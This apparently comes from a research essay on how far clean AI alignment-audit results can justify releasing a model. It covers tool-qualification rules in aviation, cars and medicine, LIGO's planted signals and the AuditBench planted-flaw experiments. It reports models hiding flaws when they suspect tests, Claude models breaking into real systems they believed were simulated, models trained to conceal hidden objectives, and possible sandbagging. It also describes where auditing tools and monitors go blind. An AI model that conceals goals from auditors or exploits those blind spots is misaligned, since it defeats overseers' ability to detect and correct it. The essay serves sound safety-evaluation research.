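Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is flawed. A behavioural test catches 90% of flawed models that behave naturally and none that hide their flaws, and it raises no false alarms. If no flawed model hides, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw to 1.1%. If 96% of flawed models suspect the test and all of those hide, a clean result lowers it only to 9.7%. If only half of those that suspect the test hide, the chance is 5.6%. That is still too high for release if releasing a flawed model is 20 times as bad as holding back a sound one, which puts the threshold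 at 4.8%. The value of a clean result therefore depends heavily on the share of flawed models that would hide, which nobody has measured.

More tests of the same kind would not help, so testers have to make the tests harder to recognise or reduce the model's suspicion itself. In its audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried steering the model away from the idea that it was being tested, using nine evaluations. In the three where suspicion was noticeable to begin with, stronger steering reduced both spoken and unspoken suspicion. If a model behaves just as well with its suspicion suppressed, its good behaviour is better evidence. This assumes that the steering removes the suspicion and does not merely stop the model and the text tool from expressing it.

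Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercise and they were online. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A model that thinks nothing is at stake may do things it would otherwise refuse to do, so bad test results can mislead testers, just as good ones can.

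In replays by the UK AI Security Institute, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 did and said more often that they were being tested. They may be better behaved, better at recognizing tests, or both, which makes progress hard to measure.

### How soon errors come to light

Many errors in a safety audit do little harm. If the auditors had missed the faulty training examples in Opus 4.6, some users would have received puzzling answers in Russian, complained, and prompted a correction. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't withdraw copies that other people have downloaded or undo everything a model has already done. The conditions that errors be minor and correctable therefore hold for some of the problems auditors look for, but not for the ones that matter most in a release decision.

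Correcting an error later also requires somebody to notice it. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for hacking incidents and found three. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across this set in August 2026 while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. They found it about seven months after it happened, partly because an outsider was going to look at the records.

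Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Finding these four was a check on the search, but a very small one. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

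### How much a release depends on the tools

According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic accepts that decisions about whether a model is ready, and which safeguards it needs, can depend on the quality of the tests. It gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide, which would do well on a test that counted refusals but would fail people who needed help.

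Anthropic bases its case on more than one instrument. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, also draws on experience with earlier models, monitoring during training, and evidence about whether the model can keep secrets or reason without showing its work. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about the danger from misaligned models, meaning models whose behaviour or goals depart from what their developers intended. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model everywhere is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models and of training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the details of how it trained the models in question, and its alignment assessment of them. The text tool would contribute only to the assessment.

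This is a reasonable way to argue, and it resembles the three separate arguments about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. It works best when the lines of support can fail independently, which is not entirely true here. Earlier models are reassuring only if someone would have noticed misalignment in them, and people looked for it with similar instruments. The initial 10% in the developer's example would then partly depend on the same kind of tool as the clean report. If such tools miss some problem, earlier models that seemed sound may have had it too.

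The company also claims that even if the assessment is wrong and a model has severe misalignment that nobody has noticed, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. That is some protection, but the claim is modest, so much still depends on the misalignment not being there. The company lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

It is less clear what result would have stopped a release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's latest models, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low and thinks the company's process usually leads to good decisions. But Mowshowitz complains that the company collects a great deal of data and then decides on "vibes", and asks what score would have put Mythos 5.2 over the next threshold for biological risk. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell how much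 weight a test carried, or whether it could have changed the decision at all.

Outside reviewers have seen more of the reasoning than the public has. METR (2026) examined an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

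METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

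In the threshold formula's terms, a low *L* reassured METR more than a low *p* did. A model with limited abilities can do only limited harm, even if it is misaligned and every instrument has missed it. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. If they would not have, the report's verdict of low risk rested partly on methods that would have given the same result either way. The same verdict on a more capable model would then come with a higher *L* and no better reason to think *p* was low.

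## How engineers and regulators match evidence for a tool to the consequences of error

More capable AI models will need better inspection methods, but AI companies have no agreed rule for how much better. Engineers who build aircraft and cars have such rules for their own tools, and some medical regulators have proposed them. Broadly, these rules require more evidence when an error would do more harm, although the amount also depends a lot on what else could catch the error.

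### Tools for aircraft software

Aircraft programmers use some tools to write code and others to check it for mistakes. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, gives each program a level from A to D according to how serious its failure would be, with A for programs whose failure could be catastrophic. A companion document, DO-330, sets out the evidence engineers need to provide for a tool, a process they call qualification. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, accepts this approach but does not require it, according to its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

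Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing aircraft software, explains that engineers must qualify a tool if they use it to meet an objective of the DO-178C standard without verifying its output. The standard then assigns the tool one of five qualification levels, of which level 1 is the most demanding.

| What the tool could do | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error, because its output becomes part of the software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
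| Miss an error, when engineers use its result to cut back other checks | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Miss an error, when the other checks stay in place | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The required qualification level in the bottom row is the same whatever the stakes. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that DO-178C requires several layers of verification, so another check may catch what the tool misses. If engineers drop one of those checks because of the tool's result, more depends on the tool, and the tool needs a higher qualification level when used on the most critical software.

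At level 5, users must show that the tool does what they need in the setting where they will use it. At level 4, the developer must also describe everything the tool does, give more detail about its design, and verify that the tool matches the description. If the developer can't provide all this, Pothon says, engineers may still qualify the tool at level 5, but only to check the material it directly examines, not to justify dropping other checks.

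### Tools for cars

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes its four grades of risk, from A (the lowest) to D (the highest). Engineers assign a grade to each part of the car, but the grade alone doesn't determine how much evidence they need about a tool.

Engineers start by asking whether a fault in the tool could put an error into the car or hide one already there. If they can't tell, they must assume it could, as Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues explain in *ISO 26262*. They then ask how confident they are that someone would prevent or notice the tool's mistakes. Bagnara (2021), in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*, describes the lowest of the three answers as "low or unknown" confidence. So engineers who don't know whether anyone would catch the tool's errors must assume that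 they would probably slip through. This is a little like maximin, because ignorance is treated the same as the worst case.

The answers together determine whether the tool's confidence level is 1, 2 or 3. A level 1 tool needs no qualification, because either it can do no harm or someone will very probably catch its errors. The term "confidence level" causes some confusion. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* describes level 1 as high confidence, while Bagnara describes it as a requirement for only low confidence, and both are reasonable descriptions of a tool that needs little trust.

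The car part's risk grade matters at levels 2 and 3. TÜV SÜD's *ISO 26262 Certificates for Tools*, a presentation from a German testing company, lists the methods that the standard's first edition highly recommends for a level 3 tool:

- For risk grades A and B, engineers can point to a good record in comparable use or evaluate how the vendor developed the tool.
- For grades C and D, they should validate the tool or show that its makers developed it in accordance with a safety standard.

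For a level 2 tool, the stricter methods are preferred only at grade D. A good record therefore counts for less as the risk rises. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten made a similar argument about doctors who use opaque AI systems.

A tool's track record can be a poor guide to its reliability. TÜV SÜD notes that tools often change and that people use them for different purposes, so last year's record may in effect describe a different tool. Wide use doesn't guarantee reliability either. *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026) reports that one program written to search for faults in Simulink, a widely used tool for designing control systems, found eight new bugs, and another found nine.

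### One code checker under both standards

Suppose a team has a tool that flags lines in a program that might divide by zero. Like the developer's text tool, it can miss an error. If the team tests the program anyway, the tests will very probably catch any error the tool missed, but if the team skips those tests because the tool found nothing, nobody else is likely to find the error.

| What the team does | Aircraft, level D | Aircraft, level A | Car, grade A | Car, grade D |
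|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the checker and the tests | Qualification level 5 | Qualification level 5 | No qualification | No qualification |
| Skips the tests after a clean report | Qualification level 5 | Qualification level 4 | Good record or evaluation of the vendor's process | Validation or development to a safety standard |

Under both standards, higher stakes call for stronger evidence that this checker works only if the team relies on it in place of the tests. The car standard also waives qualification when the tests would catch the checker's mistakes. Slotosch and colleagues point out that DO-178C makes no such allowance when a tool's errors would be caught elsewhere.

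That credit can save a lot of work. Slotosch and colleagues analysed 37 tools that a company used to develop car software. Eleven needed qualification under the original process, but only one did after the company added extra checks and restrictions. Many of these additions were simple, such as recording every instruction to a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run) and asking a person to inspect the record. Slotosch and colleagues also suggest using two independently developed tools for the same job, but warn that both may contain the same bought-in component and fail together.

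Bagnara says that when engineers validate a tool, they must do so in their own working environment and with the exact settings they will use. The C programming language has 112 details that each compiler can define in its own way. If someone changes a single compiler option and forgets to update the checker to match, the checker may analyse a different program from the one that will run in the car. Its record under the old settings would then be a poor guide to its reliability.

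### Computer models in medicine

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers has a standard called V&V 40 for deciding how far to trust a computer model of a medical device, such as a simulation of the physical forces on it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) borrowed the standard's main ideas for *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), its draft guidance for companies that use an AI model to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality.

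A company first states the question it wants to answer and exactly what the model will contribute. It then assesses the risk of relying on the model, which combines the model's influence (how much its output counts relative to other evidence) with the consequence of a wrong decision. Finally, the company plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is good enough for that use.

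In FDA's main example, a company is testing Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants an AI model to predict who is at low risk, so that those people can go home. The company will base this decision only on the model, so the model's influence is high. A wrong prediction could leave someone seriously ill at home without proper treatment, so the consequence is also high. FDA rates the overall risk as high.

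An AI system inspects images of Drug B vials to see whether each contains the right amount. A wrong amount could lead to medication errors, so FDA again rates the consequence as high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from every batch. That gives the AI system less influence, so the overall risk is only medium.

An extra measurement reduces how much depends on the AI system being right, though a badly filled vial is still just as dangerous. The developer's executive, who has little besides a clean report, is in the same position as the company with Drug A. Anthropic uses its text tool alongside other evidence, so its decisions depend less on the tool, provided the other evidence wouldn't fail for the same reasons.

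FDA says in draft guidance that a high-risk model should meet stricter performance criteria than a low-risk one, and that the company should describe those criteria in more detail. It leaves the figures to discussion with the company. The guidance would not be binding even if finalized, and FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still lists it as a draft. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in July that the departure of several senior officials had made the pace of the agency's work on AI uncertain.

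In March 2026, the FDA issued draft guidance on alternatives to animal testing, such as cell-based tests and computer models. According to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026), the FDA can consider a method that lacks formal validation, and the method may help address a specific safety concern alongside other evidence if it suits that purpose. Similarly, in ordinary science, an unvalidated instrument can contribute evidence without settling the question.

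FDA has taken a more uniform approach in drug manufacturing. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against "Over-Reliance" on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) reports that an expert must review any output from an AI agent before the company acts on it. The article raises the question of whether a company could do less review as it validates a tool more thoroughly. A graded rule would allow that, but FDA has not said whether it will.

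### How much testing can show

Suppose engineers test a tool *n* times without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 60 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 5%. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if one trial fails.

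Only cases with a known problem count as trials when bounding a tool's miss rate, so 3,000 trials require 3,000 such cases. These must also resemble the cases the tool will be used on, because a checker that catches 3,000 obvious errors may still miss a subtle one.

For the most critical aircraft systems, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the same formula, showing this through testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would reduce that to 340 years.

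Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Roughly, if someone starts with no strong opinion about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

After running for 1,000 hours without failing, the program has a 99% chance of lasting another 10 hours and a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. Its chance of lasting a billion hours is about one in a million. Anyone who is confident after such a short test that it will last a billion hours must have been nearly that confident beforehand, so most of their confidence came from something other than the test.

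Littlewood and Strigini considered evidence of software reliability other than tests, including good engineering practice and experience with similar programs. They thought that combining such evidence with tests would help, but not enough to validate software at the most extreme levels of reliability.

Engineers can have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one version's mistake doesn't matter if the others are right. This works very well if the versions fail independently. But Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that engineers can't establish this independence by testing at the level of reliability that life-critical software requires.

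Suppose two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 runs. If their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in 10 billion runs. If 1% of the failures are shared, they will fail together about once in 10 million runs, a thousand times as often. Ruling out that rate would take about 30 million runs without a joint failure. In experiments, separately written programs have failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict.

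Software safety standards mostly grade how carefully people work. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) says ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that enough rigour in developing software will reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The standard lists 83 methods for software development. An engineer who has followed the methods for the highest grade has good reason to expect fewer errors, but can't determine a failure rate from the grade.

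### What carries over to AI

In practice, the standards raise the bar for relying on a tool when the stakes are higher. Two teams can have the same test results for the same code checker, but those results may allow only the team with the less critical software to skip its other tests. The standards govern only what the teams do, though, so they are consistent with either view of what the teams are justified in believing. A purist can read the levels as thresholds for action, while Fantl and McGrath could add that the team with the more critical software isn't justified in believing the checker's clean report.

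The rules probably fit best with the view that stakes affect whether to accept a result. Aviation engineers say a tool's result gets "certification credit" when the regulator accepts it as meeting one of the standard's objectives. An engineer could privately be just as sure of a result that gets no credit.

The executive's threshold for action depends on how the harm from a bad release compares with the loss from waiting, but the aircraft and car grades are based only on the danger from a failure, not on what is lost by doing without a tool. Pothon says the committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage the use of tools, because they may be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis. If the requirements for a tool were too strict, engineers might go back to checking by hand and miss more errors.

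A bigger difficulty for AI is that these schemes assume engineers can list the ways a tool might fail and test it on cases with known answers. Bagnara says a good set of tests has thousands of cases for a code checker and tens of thousands for a compiler. Someone can write a program that divides by zero and see whether the checker reports the error, and nothing will be working to conceal it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* describes a medical example in which researchers tested software for detecting diabetic eye disease against the judgements of eye specialists. Auditors looking for hidden goals have no comparable specialists whose judgements they could use. The same work shows that if two explanations fit every observation equally well, collecting more observations of the same kind won't show which is right.

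If the developer applied the car standard to its text tool, the tool would get confidence level 3, because it could miss a dangerous flaw and nobody knows whether anyone else would catch it. For a release with very high stakes, the standard would then highly recommend two methods. One is validation, which requires answers the developer doesn't have. The other is developing the tool according to a safety standard, which would be easier to document, but a carefully built tool could still fail to detect hidden goals.

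Critics complain that qualification can turn into paperwork. Siemens argues that auditing a vendor's development process doesn't guarantee that anyone followed it. Siemens sells tools that it qualifies by validation, so it has a reason to favour that method, but its point is hard to dispute. Bagnara calls boasts about "certified tools" a marketing hoax, because engineers can qualify a tool only for a particular use in a particular setting. The extra checks that spared ten tools from qualification also depend on how carefully people do them. Someone who has inspected a hundred compiler records without finding a problem may not read the next one closely.

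Siemens also warns about claims that a report covers all future versions of a tool. Such a claim would be a particular problem for the text tool, since its makers build it from copies of the model they want to study. Each new model needs a new version of the tool, and evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one.

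## What evidence would be owed before relying on such an instrument

The car standard would require the developer to validate its text tool, but would not specify how well the tool must perform. The required performance is easy to calculate in the running example.

Suppose the auditors investigate every alarm and discard the false ones, so that a sound model always ends up with a clean record. A working tool will catch a flaw sooner or later, so after many clean reports a flaw can remain only if the tool is blind. If *b* is the chance that the tool is blind and the chance of a flaw was 10% to begin with, the chance of a flaw is now

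$$\frac{0.1\,b}{0.1\,b+0.9}.$$

If *b*, the chance that the instrument is blind, is 20%, this probability is about 2.2%. If releasing a flawed model is 1,000 times as bad as holding back a sound one, the executive needs this probability to be below 0.1%, which requires *b* to be below about 0.9%. In general, *b* has to be below 9*D*/*L*, where *L* is the harm from releasing a flawed model and *D* is the harm from holding back a sound one. If *L* is only 20 times *D*, *b* can be as high as 45%.

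Running the tool again won't help, as the calculation with repeated reports showed. The executive needs enough evidence about the tool itself to cut the chance that it is blind from 20% to under 1%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives a rule for safety tests that gives the same answer. A clean result has to be much less likely from a dangerous model than from an acceptable one. The highest ratio of these two probabilities that the executive can accept is 1 divided by the product of the loss ratio and the initial odds of danger, which here is 1/(1,000 × 1/9), or 0.9%.

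### Planted cases

The most direct test for blindness is to plant a flaw and see whether the tool finds it. If the tool misses a flaw that a working tool would catch 95% of the time, the chance that it is blind rises from 20% to 83%. If it catches the flaw, it isn't blind, at least to flaws like that one.

Physicists at LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory, have planted fake signals in their own data without telling the people who analyse it. Under a 2007 plan by the LIGO Scientific Collaboration, the organisers would choose the number of fake signals at random, with a 37% chance of none. Analysts who found a signal therefore couldn't assume it was fake.

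One early planted signal tested both the detectors and a rule for discarding data. Analysts rejected the candidate because the ground in Louisiana had been shaking at the time. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) explains that if the candidate had not been a planted signal, the analysts would probably have pursued it and concluded that the shaking had not caused it.

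In September 2010, insiders moved the mirrors in LIGO and in Virgo, a detector in Italy, to imitate two dense objects spiralling together. The analysts found the signal, then had to estimate how often noise alone would produce a similar signal. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes the method. The analysts shifted one detector's data in time against another's, so that no real wave could appear in both at once, and counted the matches that remained. After a hundred shifts, they could say only that noise would produce one less than once in 23 years. They then tried every possible five-second shift of four months of data, equivalent to about 200,000 years of observation, and estimated a rate of once in 7,000 years.

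Checking the signal took six months, according to Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It*. Fairhurst's *The Big Dog "GW event"!* shows that telescopes searched parts of the sky where the signal might have come from. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves* recounts that the physicists knew the signal might have been planted, but wrote and approved a paper announcing a discovery before anyone told them whether it was. A talk archived by LIGO (2017) counts the exercise as a success because the physicists had agreed for the first time on what evidence a discovery would need.

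Catching one planted signal is weak evidence of the catch rate, but the exercise tested everything from the mirrors to the editing of the paper. The organisers also knew what to imitate, because general relativity predicts the shape of the wave. AI auditors lack that advantage. In September 2015 the detectors picked up another strong signal, which nobody had planted.

Anthropic's researchers ran a comparable audit game in 2025, in which teams searched a model for an objective that others had planted. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, and Anthropic later tried the text tool on it. The researchers trained it on invented documents about a nonexistent Oxford study. The study listed 52 things, such as chocolate in recipes, that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, supposedly give higher scores for. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these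 and to hide that it was doing so.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier success at this task depended crucially on access to the model's training data. That data contained the invented documents, which amount to a written description of the flaw. A goal that nobody planted may have no such description.

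More encouragingly, some auditing agents succeeded with the text tool without access to the training data. But a language model processes text in a series of layers, and the team chose a layer where earlier research had already located something related to the planted objective. The output from versions of the tool that read a later layer mentioned some of the model's odd preferences but never reward models, so it missed the root cause. Knowing the answer helped the testers pick a version that worked, but auditors of a new model wouldn't know which layer to read.

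Sheshadri and colleagues then built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations. They instilled each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model, with various extra tools, and made ten guesses about what was wrong. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

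With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58%. It used another model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity did worse than this one, and some did worse than conversation alone.

Success also depended heavily on how the testers had made the target. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. A developer that had tested its tool only on the easiest group would have badly overestimated how well it worked.

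An average detection rate can also hide a tool's inability to find certain kinds of flaw. With conversation alone, the agent identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. A tool that catches half of all planted flaws may catch each kind half the time, or catch half the kinds every time and always miss the rest. The second tool is much more dangerous to rely on, because repeating the test won't reveal the flaws it misses. Testers should therefore report results separately for each kind of flaw.

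### From planted flaws to natural ones

Suppose the text tool has caught every planted flaw, and the auditors still think there is a 5% chance that it cannot detect natural ones. After any number of clean reports, the chance of a flaw stays near 0.55%, more than five times what the executive can accept when *L* is 1,000 times *D*. More planted cases of the same kind won't lower it, because the remaining doubt is whether planted flaws resemble natural ones.

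Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on a narrow behaviour alters a small and readable part of its internal activity, so their models may be easier to audit than one whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely. But natural flaws could be easier to find, since nobody will have trained the model to deny them. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and Sheshadri and colleagues sensibly recommend testing tools on models made in many different ways.

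Testing a tool on more kinds of flaw helps more than testing it on more examples of the same kinds, but it takes many kinds. By the rule of three, a tool would have to catch all of about 330 different kinds to show with 95% confidence that it misses less than 0.9% of kinds. A tool that caught all 14 kinds in AuditBench could still miss 19% of kinds. These figures also assume that testers draw the flaws they plant from the same population as natural flaws, which is the point in dispute.

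### A second instrument

If the developer had two tools, a flaw would escape both only if neither could detect it. The table assumes many clean reports from each tool and, as before, a 10% initial chance of a flaw. The last column gives the largest ratio of *L* to *D* at which the executive could release the model.

| Evidence about the tools | Chance that every tool is blind | Chance of a flaw | Largest ratio |
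|---|---|---|---|
| One untested tool | 20% | 2.2% | 45 |
| One tool with a 5% chance of blindness | 5% | 0.55% | 180 |
| Two such tools, blind together 4% of the time | 4% | 0.44% | 225 |
| Two such tools, independently blind | 0.25% | 0.03% | 3,600 |

The second tool helps a great deal if its blindness is independent of the first tool's, but hardly at all if the two are usually blind in the same cases. When *L* is 1,000 times *D*, release is justified only if the second tool is blind in fewer than about 18% of the cases where the first one is.

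Hacking's microscopes were a good combination because they depended on different physics. The text tool and an activation oracle, another language model trained to describe activations, would probably be a poor combination, because both put the same kind of internal activity into words and so both could miss whatever is hard to verbalise.

Planted cases can also help, since testers can count how often two tools miss the same flaw. One behaviour planted in AuditBench was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely found it through conversation, and none of the five tools that worked on the model's internals helped. But when another tool made the target model write the user's side of many conversations, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.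 A developer would learn more by adding that tool to an audit than by adding a sixth tool that reads activations.

Kaur points out that many tests can fail together. If a model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that someone is testing it, every behavioural result reflects that strategy, and no number of these tests can reveal more about the model than the strategy does.

### Predictions, sound models and outsiders

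Even a tool that detects flaws can mislead auditors if they decide what counts as a warning after reading its output. They can prevent this by writing down in advance which descriptions will count as warnings, how much text they will sample and what result will stop the release. Kaur wants developers to register such plans before deciding on deployment. This would also answer Mowshowitz's complaint that outsiders can't tell what score would have changed Anthropic's decision. LIGO's physicists did something similar when they approved their paper before learning whether the signal was real.

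Passing a registered prediction is little evidence that a tool works if a tool that detects nothing would also pass. A tool that never reported suspicion would have passed the test with more realistic scenarios, where readings only had to fall or stay the same, but failed the steering test, where readings had to rise when the team steered the model in one direction and fall when it steered in the other. A tool that produced random readings would get the order right on all six evaluations only about once in 47,000 attempts.

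The auditors should also run the tool on acceptable models. Kaur describes a hypothetical attack that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones. A developer could advertise the 90%, but the attack's failure on a particular model would be weak evidence that the model was safe. AuditBench can't supply the success rate on acceptable models, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent is told to identify it.

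False alarms can also mislead an investigation. One AuditBench tool altered the target model's internal activity to make the model more honest. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, the auditing agent pursued these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

Nobody can be sure that a model used for this purpose is sound, though. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the quirks their base model already had, so some apparent false alarms may have been true. The running example also assumes that auditors discard only false alarms. If they wrongly explain away every alarm of a certain kind, as LIGO's analysts might have done by blaming shaking ground, the audit can't detect that kind of flaw.

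Outside replication can expose errors in the developer's software and choices that happened to favour a release. Kaur defines a replication as starting again with a different operator or a fresh random start, so an expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each one based on the last, has run one trial. But outsiders who use the developer's tool will miss whatever it misses, so they should bring their own planted cases and preferably another tool.

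### How much a test result can establish

Kaur argues that critics of safety tests sometimes overstate their case. If a dangerous model would give harmful answers to 1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence that a model is acceptable than a single harmful answer would be that it is dangerous, because either model would be expected to give some harmful answers over that many prompts. At a tenth of those rates, the clean result is very weak evidence. At the original rates, 915 clean prompts would make a dangerous model 100 times less likely relative to an acceptable one. If the dangerous model gave a harmful answer only once in 10,000 prompts, and the acceptable one half as often, it would take about 92,000. Prompts that are variations on a few templates provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts.

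A more discriminating test needs far fewer trials. Suppose a skilled team can draw out the harm from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. Each independent campaign that fails divides the odds of danger by nine, so three would divide them by 729. The developer needs a factor of only about 111 when *L* is 1,000 times *D*. The calculation seems right, but Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and a real team would have to measure the 90% on a model known to have the problem. If the new model is better at recognising tests than that reference model was, the 90% will be too high.

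Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examines multi-stage tests of AI agents. Software may generate the tasks, a model may play the user, and another model may grade the result. If these stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of what the test is supposed to measure, only 42% survives. Caban calls this a heuristic, not a theorem, and it is hard to say exactly what a percentage of validity means. But the problem is real. In one study Caban cites, agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks.

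Caban also surveyed 55 papers and found that 26 gave no measure of how well graders agreed after allowing for chance. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Caban proposes a minimum of 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is deployed. This standard rises with the stakes, but it covers only agreement, and Caban acknowledges that graders who all read the same misleading description can agree perfectly and be wrong.

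In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) tried to weigh the evidence in an actual safety argument. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth and awareness of its situation that it would need to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers used confirmation theory, which compares how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false.

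The reviewers judged that the same test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in deployment. One reason was that DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone concealing anything.

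Barrett and colleagues gave their verdicts in words because they thought any figures would be too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two members who did the weighing found it a useful discipline but couldn't directly use the results. The same caution applies to the 0.9% in the developer's example. It shows how much evidence the executive would need, but no auditor could honestly report having reached exactly that figure. The reviewers were also unsure whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on deployment, and they deliberately looked for faults in it.

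### Whether anyone can supply the evidence

An optimist can point to LIGO, where physicists planted test signals for years before they found a natural one. AI auditors have begun similar work. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models so that others can test new tools on them, and the text tool can sometimes expose an objective that its own training text never mentioned. Three good independent test campaigns would provide better evidence than a huge benchmark. Real incidents will also provide some natural flaws to test against.

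Pessimists reply that LIGO's physicists had a theory of what they were looking for, and that a deceptive model, unlike a gravitational wave, may try to avoid detection. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda doubt that researchers can yet label examples of strategic deception reliably enough to measure a detector's accuracy. Barrett and colleagues argue, from experience in other industries, that behavioural tests alone can't provide enough assurance about an opaque model for a highly critical decision.

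Whether enough evidence can be gathered probably depends on the stakes and the kind of flaw. Showing that the chance of blindness is below 45% seems achievable now for flaws that resemble the planted ones. Getting it below 9%, as required when *L* is 100 times *D*, might be possible with several dissimilar tools and a wide range of planted flaws. It is hard to see how anyone could currently justify a figure below 0.9% for a goal that a capable model has reason to hide. Better tools alone wouldn't change that, because the main obstacle is inferring from results on planted flaws how well the tools detect natural ones.

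### Working without it

A developer that can't provide enough evidence that its tool is reliable can still use it to find problems, since auditors can confirm an alarm by other means. But the decision to release should rest on other evidence, and the safety documents shouldn't cite the tool's clean reports as a reason to release.

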